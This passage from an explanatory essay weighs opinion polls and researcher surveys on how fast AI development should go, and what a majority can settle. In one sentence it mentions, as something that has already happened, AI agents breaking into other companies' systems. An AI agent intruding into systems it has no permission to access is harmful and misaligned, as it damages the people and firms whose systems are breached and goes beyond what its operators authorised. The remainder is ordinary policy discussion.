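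AI researchers are much more divided. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some of its participants what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Participants were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about falling behind a rival. The answers are three years old and predate AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so researchers might answer differently today.

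### What a majority can settle

Opinion polls can show that the public hasn't given its permission. The American figures suggest that the United States, where most of the leading companies are, isn't close to having the majority Haggstrom wanted before any dangerous launch. They are also evidence against any politician's claim that voters are impatient for faster AI. But the 64 per cent of adults who call the pace too fast don't necessarily support any particular law. Some of them might oppose a licence for new models, or a treaty with China.

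Majority support for slower AI development doesn't make it the better course. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, but that didn't make such marriages wrong. Public opinion also can't settle how likely AI is to kill everyone, because that depends on how the systems work. If most people think AI is dangerous because they saw it in a film, their opinion is poor evidence of danger, though they still have a right to a say in what the government does about it.

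Polls also give a person with a slight preference the same weight as one whose life depends on the outcome. A woman with motor neurone disease who wants faster AI development counts once, and so does a healthy man who finds chatbots annoying. Equal weighting is appropriate in an election, where each citizen should have an equal say, but it is a bad way to work out which future contains less suffering, because she loses far more if treatment comes too late than he does if he has to put up with chatbots.

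Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the people a decision about superintelligence would affect, and they are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 34 per cent in the typical country and 16 per cent in South Korea. People can be concerned about AI without wanting its development to slow down, so these figures don't show how a worldwide vote on the pace of AI development would turn out.
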